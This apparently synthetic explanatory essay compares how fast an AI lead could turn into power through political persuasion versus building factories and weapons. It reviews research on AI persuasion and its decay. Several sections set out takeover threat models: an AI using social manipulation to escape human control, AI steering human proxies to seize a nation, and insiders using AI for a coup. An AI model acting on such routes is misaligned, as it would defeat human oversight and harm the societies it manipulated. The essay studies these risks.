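# How fast political influence can be gained, compared with the time it takes to build factories and weapons

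## The claim and how to test it

People who study the risks of advanced AI have long asked how an actor with much better AI than everyone else could turn it into power. The actor might be a company, a government, a small group inside either, or an AI system acting for itself. One way is to build data centres, power infrastructure, factories, robots or weapons. Another is to influence the decisions of people who already own or command such things. Some writers suspect that the second, political way is quicker, because construction takes years and a conversation takes minutes.

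Testing that suspicion requires a few exact terms. An AI lead is the period during which one company or state has markedly more capable AI systems than any rival. Political influence is the ability to change what voters, officials or leaders decide. Political control is the ability to give orders that the state's officials and forces obey. A president's trusted adviser has influence, while the president has control for as long as the ministries and the army comply. Conversion time is how long a given route takes to turn an AI lead into usable power. Much usable power falls well short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination.

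### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI lead may be short.
2. Physical buildout on a scale that matters takes longer than the lead lasts.
3. Persuasion needs no new hardware, because the computers that run the AI and the screens that reach people already exist.
4. The people whom an AI could persuade already command factories, money and armed forces.
5. Therefore persuasion is the faster route from an AI lead to power.

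The conclusion doesn't follow as stated. If persuasion needs no new hardware, it can start at once, but it may still take a long time to finish. The next election may be three years away, or a minister may agree to everything and then find that parliament does not. The argument also needs the premise that the whole political route, from the first conversation to the order that soldiers or officials carry out, takes less time than the lead lasts. That premise is mostly about laws, institutions and human habits, and only slightly about AI.

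The length of the lead is uncertain too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives very rough estimates of how far the slower superpower trailed the faster one in six strategic technologies of the Cold War. The gaps were 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. A company could build a factory in 60 months, but could barely choose a site in one.

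A lead measured in calendar months can also look smaller than it is. Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When it finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months away from that first milestone. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a newsletter article from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could make much faster algorithmic progress and gain a huge advantage over its rivals. If that is right, the lead may last long enough for its holder to build factories and weapons too, which would make persuasion less appealing.

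The premise that certain people already command factories and forces is the most secure of the four. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to take it seriously in a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group thread on Bostrom's book. He thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would lose many of its productive assets to confiscation by force than that it would begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. On this view, owning the factories does little to protect a firm that has no hold over the people who command the army. The atomic bomb is a similar case, because the state controlled it and its designers did not command the bombers. Grace remarked in the same thread that the United States might have dominated the world with its early atomic monopoly, but that a small group involved in the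 project could hardly have done so.

### Social manipulation and human proxies

The idea that an AI could gain power by persuasion goes back at least to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter from the same reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Bostrom defines these powers relative to other agents, so an AI that argues better than any human would not have the social manipulation superpower if the officials it faced had equally good AI advisers.

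The claim ranks politics ahead of construction, which reverses Bostrom's ranking. In his scenario the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, then acts openly. Persuasion mostly serves the secret preparation, when the AI still needs humans to do physical work for it. He allowed that a superintelligence might take power by hijacking political processes, but he thought this might be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed. The claim's ranking makes sense only for someone who doubts that such machinery will be available during the lead and expects ordinary factories and robots instead.

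Later writing considers people who control AI as well as AI systems themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the report behind the newsletter article, warns that a few high-ranking people in a government or an AI company might keep the strongest systems to themselves. These systems would outdo humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks, and the people controlling them could use them to build up enough power to stage a coup. Like the earlier writing, the report lists persuasion as one ability among several and does not claim that it comes first.

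The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives the fullest defence of persuasion as a sufficient route. It proposes that an AI could help a human proxy, or more realistically several, take over a nation, dropping those who fail and backing those who make progress. Humans have taken over nations without AI. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. AI surveillance should make future dictators' subordinates easier to control. The post names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, because their models write code that runs almost everywhere and their chat products reach almost a billion people.

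That argument is about what is possible. Its author does not expect events to go this way, because he imagines "far quicker paths", including research towards self-replicating nanoscale machinery. He and Bostrom therefore agree that persuasion is the slower route, and anyone who thinks it is faster needs evidence from elsewhere.

### The objection that power is close to an efficient market

The post answers an objection that a friend raised with its author. In finance, a market is efficient when traders have already taken every easy profit. The friend held that something similar is mostly true of power. Ambitious people have been looking for easy ways to gain it for as long as there have been states, so few remain. A hacker can also take control of a computer's operating system suddenly, whereas people in a society notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back.

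In reply, the author grants that something like an efficient market has existed, but argues that it has not withstood political geniuses in troubled times. Dictators are far more likely than other people to have sought power openly and methodically, and he takes this as evidence that they gained it through skill and not only luck. This is some evidence, but the most important number is missing: how many equally ambitious and methodical people failed. He concedes that most of them do.

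His answer on luck weakens the claim more. He says an AI can spend years failing, as Lenin did until war gave him an opportunity. A patient AI with no rivals could wait that long, but a company or state with a twelve-month lead could not, unless it can cause a crisis itself, which he thinks is possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written several scenarios of AI takeover, reached a moderate version of the friend's view some years earlier. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and gradually, and defences to improve alongside them, so that public reasoning would deteriorate, but not massively. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned more generally how closely power follows from intelligence. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8* reports that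 Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the larger brain brings no comparable gain in power.

Some doubts about raw ability now look mistaken. One commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that superhuman persuasion would come long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution had already tuned the human mind for persuading other humans. By June 2026, Clark (2026) was reporting in *Import AI 462* on experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text. That result doesn't refute the efficient-market objection, which concerns how a whole society responds over time rather than who wins a single conversation. The objection can be tested, because if society reacts quickly, the effect of a new method of influence should shrink as people, rivals and institutions get used to it.

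In another exchange under the same post, a commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade people but could not run a civilisation without them. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and take over afterwards. In that scenario, persuasion comes before the physical buildout rather than replacing it, so the time to takeover includes both.

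### How delays combine

When one step can begin only after another has ended, their durations add up. If a ministry needs two months to draft a measure and parliament then needs six to pass it, the process takes eight months. Steps that run at the same time take only as long as the longest of them. If the ministry also spends four months hiring staff while parliament deliberates, the total is still eight months, and hiring faster would not shorten it.

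A route matters only if it finishes before the lead ends. If the lead lasts L months and its holder begins a route *a* months into it, then *a* plus the conversion time must not exceed L. Political influence has an advantage that this comparison omits, because partial success can extend the lead. A government that agrees to restrict a rival's chips or halt its training runs gives the holder more time to finish the route.

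How much AI can shorten a route depends on which of its delays are compressible, meaning that more or better thinking can shorten them. Design, planning and drafting are examples. Other delays are fixed, such as the wait for a legal election date, and no amount of intelligence or effort can shorten them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast technological progress would do to institutions, uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for the mismatch that results when some processes speed up and others don't. People's thinking, learning and dealings with one another are hard to speed up, and many political institutions keep rigid schedules. The paper compares a tenfold speed-up of technology with a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

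Let T be the time that a route takes today, f the share of that time that is compressible, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the compressible part. The compressible part, fT, shrinks to fT/s. The fixed part, (1 − f)T, stays as it was. The new conversion time is therefore

T' = T[(1 − f) + f/s]

As s grows without limit, T' falls towards (1 − f)T but never below it. If half of a route's time is fixed, no AI can make the route more than twice as fast.

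A case from the same paper illustrates the formula. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If the interval was 28 days, with 15 fixed by the notice rule and 13 spent on work that AI could speed up, a tenfold speed-up of that work would still leave 16.3 days. The rule is a human decision, so someone with the authority to waive it could remove most of the remaining time.

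The following numbers are invented to illustrate a comparison between routes. A political route takes 24 months today, of which 18 are fixed, so f is 0.25. A factory route takes 36 months, of which 6 are fixed, so f is about 0.83.

| Speed-up of compressible work (s) | Political route, months | Factory route, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 24 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 9 |
| No limit | 18 | 6 |

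Today the political route is a year faster. If AI doubles the speed of the work it can accelerate, the two routes take equally long. With a tenfold speed-up, the factory takes less than half as long as the political route, and only the factory would be finished within a twelve-month lead. The claim therefore depends on which delays AI cannot shorten, as well as on which route is slower today. A strong AI could weaken the case for persuasion by shortening construction more than politics.

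The formula simplifies in two ways. It uses one value of s for all compressible work, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects much larger gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. It also treats a route as a single chain of steps, although some steps can happen at the same time. Suppose engineers spend 20 months designing a plant while its owner waits 12 months for a grid connection. The route takes 20 months. A tenfold speed-up cuts the design time to 2 months, but the route still takes 12 months because the owner has to wait for the connection.

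The invented numbers could just as easily be chosen to favour persuasion. Suppose the political route runs through a leader already in office, so it needs no election and only 3 of its 24 months are fixed. If the rest goes ten times faster, the route takes 5.1 months. Suppose also that 24 of the factory's 36 months are fixed, because the machines take that long to arrive and the work on concrete and permits can't be sped up. The factory then takes 25.2 months, so a twelve-month lead is long enough to gain the political influence but far too short to build the factory.

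## How long factories, robots and weapons take

The invented factory in the last example took 36 months, and the result depended on how many of those months AI could remove. Build times for real factories vary almost as much. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, collects build times for the kind of factory that would make robots. In China such a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months, and can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial cars in 8 months, and assembling cars is more like assembling humanoid robots than most factory work is.

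Setting up the production line takes more effort than constructing the building around it. Engineers have to install precision machines, check that they work to specification, develop the process and train the workers. They could design the process faster, but they would still have to wait for the machines to arrive and do the test runs. China builds factories faster than the West, which shows that most of the Western delay isn't physically necessary. The delay may come from permits, labour and distant suppliers, and better planning helps with only some of these.

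Converting an existing plant is quicker than building a new one in the West. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of a US assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. This partly supports the case for persuasion, since someone who wins over a carmaker saves more than a year. But persuading the carmaker and then refitting the plant could still take up most of a twelve-month lead.

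### Power and chips for data centres

A large data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, and the grid operator has to study how the new load would affect the network. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November 2026 to approve a single 12-month study process for new power stations and for loads of 50 megawatts or more. PJM said this would be twice as fast as the current process, which implies that the studies now take about two years. If the studies find that the grid needs new lines or generators, building them takes additional time.

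Much of this delay could in principle be shortened, because a grid study is largely calculation. PJM blamed duplicated studies and speculative requests, and it proposes to replace three complete impact studies with a quick screening and one full study. The timetable for the reform is harder to shorten, because an earlier round of applications must be far enough along before the new process can begin. PJM expects to accept the first applications under that process in late November 2027, and a developer who applies then would have results around the end of 2028.

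Changing the rules also takes time. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the commission ordered six regional grid operators on 18 June 2026 to defend or change their rules for large loads. All six have since filed proposals, and PJM wants its new connection services to take effect on 16 March 2027. The first new services would therefore start nine months after the order, even though the commission treats the case as pressing. Some proposals also include flexible service for customers who agree to cut their power use on request, which might let a data centre connect sooner.

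The chips in the data centre are made in factories that are harder to copy than a car plant. Denain and Rivière note that the parts that limit robot production need tolerances of micrometres, whereas semiconductors need nanometres and clean rooms. In an interview that Clark summarised, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry had vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is not written down. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by experiment. Lee's example is mainly relevant to whether AI could do without people. Whoever held an AI lead would still have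 the industry's workers, at least at first, and would need their cooperation.

### The Texas pause

A builder also needs permission, which officials can withdraw faster than anyone can build. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), large users were asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", the first group study under its new connection rules.

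The pause did not apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory or to projects that bring their own power, as Jacobs pointed out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centres facing possible delay at about 300. But the order gave the state leverage over developers. In an earlier survey, only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had answered the regulator's questions about water and power. By 5 November, 93% of 465 projects had responded to the audit.

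On 21 September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits. Campaigners found in October that some construction permits were still going through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. His office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had gathered the information it needed, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The environmental freeze lasted about eight weeks.

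The original pause on grid connections depended on the audit, which was still unfinished on 3 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that the audit was due to be completed on 10 December and its findings presented to the regulator on 17 December. Even on that schedule, the audit would take more than four months. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* quoted analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, who thought the return of permits would increase the pressure on her to take a firm stand.

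A developer cannot shorten this kind of delay through engineering, but the governor can start or end it with a letter. The case therefore shows how quickly political influence can stop construction. It is weaker evidence that influence can make construction fast, since lifting the pause only returns each project to its place in the queue.

### Weapons

New weapons take far longer than factories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The major programs are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from start to delivery, not counting six that have yet to set a new delivery date. The 43 programs that had already put a first usable version into service took 11 years on average.

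Program officials blamed delays on immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. GAO also blames the Pentagon for fixing detailed requirements years in advance and then developing each weapon in a rigid sequence. Of 40 programs that entered a route meant to take five years or less between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. A control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and 7 billion dollars when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

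Much of the delay seems to come from design work and software repair, which are compressible. Flight tests and production are less compressible. Under the delay formula, a 132-month program that is 80% compressible would still take more than 26 months even if AI did all the compressible work instantly. Someone with a short lead would do better to make more of an existing weapon than to develop a new one. GAO's averages describe the most expensive systems the United States buys, so they are a poor guide to cheap drones.

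### How fast production grows in an emergency

Denain and Rivière examined cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. They compared the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after the shock. If output multiplies by *m* each year, it doubles every 12/log₂(*m*) months. The last column below shows this doubling time.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after, months |
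|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |

A large industrial country can greatly speed up aircraft production when its government gives the work priority. American fighter output would have roughly doubled in three years at the earlier rate, but grown about 22-fold at the wartime rate. The United States did this largely by converting car factories to military production, which gave aircraft makers workers, buildings and machine tools. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, despite huge government funding.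 Rubber's short doubling time in the table is misleading on its own, because output that starts near zero can double several times and still be small.

American and European output of artillery shells grew by only 70% a year, even though the design was old and the demand urgent. Output had been flat before the war, so building new production lines was probably the slowest step. A line for a familiar product needs little design work that AI could speed up.

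Drones needed much less preparation. Makers started in small workshops, without conventional factories, and reached more than 2 million drones a year. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, because output growing 32% a year only triples in four years. The workshops are better evidence here than the growth rate, and they suggest that physical buildout takes less time for drones than for any other weapon.

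### How fast robots could follow

Denain and Rivière used these cases to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 81,000 four-legged ones, 570,000 robotic arms, 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones. Humanoid production was doubling every 6 months, but it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots doubled every 10 months, and that trend is more reliable.

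In the cases considered most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Drones fall below that range and rubber far above it. For four-legged robots, doubling every 10 months means growing by a factor of about 2.3 each year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, or a doubling every 5 months. The published range is 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones.

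The paper estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Neither number is large for a big economy, and training could go on during construction, so the time until the plants open is a harder constraint than labor.

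High-precision reducers are the only parts that currently limit humanoid robot production. A reducer is a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to produce the force needed to move a limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if all the reducers go to them. That is about 30 times current humanoid production. The supply of cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring is far from limiting production. Reducer makers already plan to expand, and Denain and Rivière think a sudden rise in demand could increase their output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Robots with dexterous hands would need many more reducers each, so production of a design with simple grippers would grow faster.

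If the shock came at the end of 2027, they expect the following yearly production rates by the end of 2030.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Projecting from the wartime cases alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The lower figures are more credible, because much of 2028 would go into building capacity. All of these estimates assume that today's industry suddenly has a reason to hurry, but that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion and robots do not yet help to build more robots. They are therefore a poor guide to what AI could add.

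### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) asks what happens when AI runs the expansion and robots do build robots. The term means rapidly accelerating physical production once AI and robots can do the work of making more robots and factories. It divides the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, while AI watches through phones or other sensors, advises each worker and plans whole factories.
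- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human workers and can together make everything needed to produce more of themselves.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and do it faster because small things take less time to make.

Human labour directed by AI matters most to someone with a short lead, because it requires no new robots. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good instructions might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple it. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could move to manual work, which could double output again. Together these gains multiply to a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

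That figure looks optimistic. The best firms are probably better partly because they employ better workers, in which case the calculation counts the same advantage twice. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials, or they would stand idle. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of these gains. It doesn't estimate how long the stage would take, and says only that AI could in principle spread such methods quickly and that human adaptability and regulation would affect the pace. Even this stage, the fastest of the physical ones, depends on the law and on millions of people accepting an AI supervisor, as well as on machinery.

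Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long autonomous factories would take to double the robot population. One is based on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself. US manufacturing in 2022 used capital worth about 2.1 times the value it added in a year, so if all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might make the capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the estimate to a year or less. This method ignores human labour costs, but Forethought expects factories that run day and night to make up for that.

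The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth 240,000 dollars a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars, it pays for itself in five months. That would be the doubling time if new factories were available as soon as they were needed, but each one would have to be built in weeks instead of one to two years. Including the cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Free AI labour in design and management then shortens it to about one year.

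Forethought's headline estimate is a doubling time of about a year, but the latest measured doubling took six years. A passage in the appendix instead gives "a few years", citing solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The longer figure has better historical support, and the difference matters a great deal to someone with a twelve-month lead.

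Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take 18 months. The fastest possible doubling might take days or weeks, by analogy with fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. Reaching those speeds would take years of slower growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doublings and whether an authoritarian state could lose the AI race but win the industrial one.

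### Binder's estimate

The researcher Damon Binder obtained a similar rate from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore also operate robots. He then uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output.

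Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no workers, but an automated economy could build the workers too. If it reinvested only half its output, its output would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

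Binder's result agrees with Forethought's but does not independently confirm it. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison between capital and output, and both calculations rely on US national accounts. Their robot calculations differ mainly in the robot's price. Binder assumes a 30,000-dollar robot that works around the clock, replacing labor paid 30 dollars an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Forethought assumes a robot that does work of similar value each day but costs more than three times as much.

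Binder's model of the transition from today's economy is the more useful part of his work for assessing a lead in AI. In the model, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants require so much capital. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder observes that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. This advantage applies only once the automated economy is running, and the machine tools needed to start it are scarce.

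He thinks the obstacles will slow growth but not stop it. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He also expects a country that banned the robots to fall behind one that allowed them. Lee is much more sceptical than Binder or Cotra. Cotra thinks AI could sustain and expand its own physical base without human help within 10 years. Lee's median estimate for this is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening in the next 20.

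None of these calculations models a first year of construction directed by an AI far more capable than any human. Binder holds technology fixed, and Forethought allows that rapid technical progress could speed up construction. The estimates are therefore evidence against building a large industrial base within a twelve-month lead, but they do not rule it out. A lead of several years would be long enough for much of what they describe, and a fleet of cheap drones could be ready sooner.

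| Buildout | Time today | Time with advanced AI, on the authors' assumptions | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Weeks, but probably only with major new technology (Forethought) | Setting up the production line; partly compressible |
| New factory in the West | 2 years or more | As above | Production line and possibly permits; partly compressible |
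| Refit of a US car plant | 6–10 months | – | Installing and testing machines; mostly fixed |
| Grid study for a data centre (PJM) | About 2 years; 12 months proposed | – | Repeated studies, compressible; waiting for a place in the queue, fixed |
| Major new US weapon | 11–12 years; under 5 for the F-15EX | – | Immature technology and software, largely compressible; physical tests, mostly fixed |
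| Doubling of artillery-shell output | About 16 months | – | Probably new production lines; mostly fixed |
| Doubling of the robot population | 6 years | About 1 year, or a few years (Forethought) | Building factories; partly compressible |
| Doubling of electricity generation | – | About 4 years, then 2 (Binder) | Building power plants; partly compressible |
| Doubling of total physical output | A few decades | Several years at first, later about 1 (Binder) | Shortage of machine tools and robots; partly compressible |

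## How quickly AI conversation changes opinions, and how quickly the change fades

Even the fastest Chinese factories take six months to build, but a chatbot can shift someone's view of a policy in about a quarter of an hour. The best evidence for this comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Clark summarised in June. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. In 18,978 text conversations, a human or an AI tried to persuade one of 6,923 people.

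In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. After the conversation, people who had talked to a persuasive AI agreed with the proposal about 13 points more than the control group did, a larger effect than any group of human partners had.

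| Human persuaders | Their effect, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

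The 13-point shift measures movement on this scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Of those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

### The volume of claims

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted AI only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Those debaters still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points.

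Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

More claims probably bring diminishing returns. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found in earlier experiments with 76,977 people that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims should have made it 7.5 points more persuasive than the restricted AI, but the difference was 4.2 points. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Telling the AI to be concise halved the length of its messages and removed about a third of its claims,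 but did not detectably weaken its effect. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to argue without facts.

A faster AI would not make these conversations much shorter, because its replies already appear almost at once. Nearly all the time is spent on the other person's reading, thinking and typing, a fixed delay of only minutes.

### How the effect fades

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept 14% of its original effect, compared with 5% for humans.

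Suppose the effect shrinks at a constant rate, so that it halves every *h* months. After *t* months, an initial effect E₀ has become

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Putting in 12.9 points at the start and 1.9 after 10 months gives

h = 10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9/1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, which corresponds to a half-life of 2 to 5 months.

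The assumption of a constant decay rate is also doubtful. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of the effect would remain after one month. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after 10 months. The two results are consistent if most of the shift disappears within weeks and what remains after the first month has a half-life of six or seven months. The results come from different models and partly different issues, so the exact curve is uncertain.

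Other follow-ups also show a rapid early fall. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge state residents. The survey asked about tuition and two kinds of government help with college costs. After five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect on the three questions combined remained. On the tuition question alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points, but the gain then shrank to about 5. The effect of a human advocate's video faded at about the same rate, so rapid fading isn't unique to AI.

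Some effects of AI conversation may last longer. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people became more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the increase had not faded after 14 days. But two weeks is a short test, and few people hear arguments against humility in that time.

### From opinions to actions

Winning an election depends on what voters think of the candidates, and AI conversations have smaller measured effects on those opinions than on opinions about policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot, Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. According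 to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

People's opinions and actions can also change independently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required a name and an email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

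The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither significantly different from zero. But with only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

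Other results strengthen the evidence for a gap between attitudes and actions. Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An AI might therefore raise turnout among a candidate's supporters without converting any opponents. Signing a petition is much easier than voting or striking, so the effect on those actions may differ in size.

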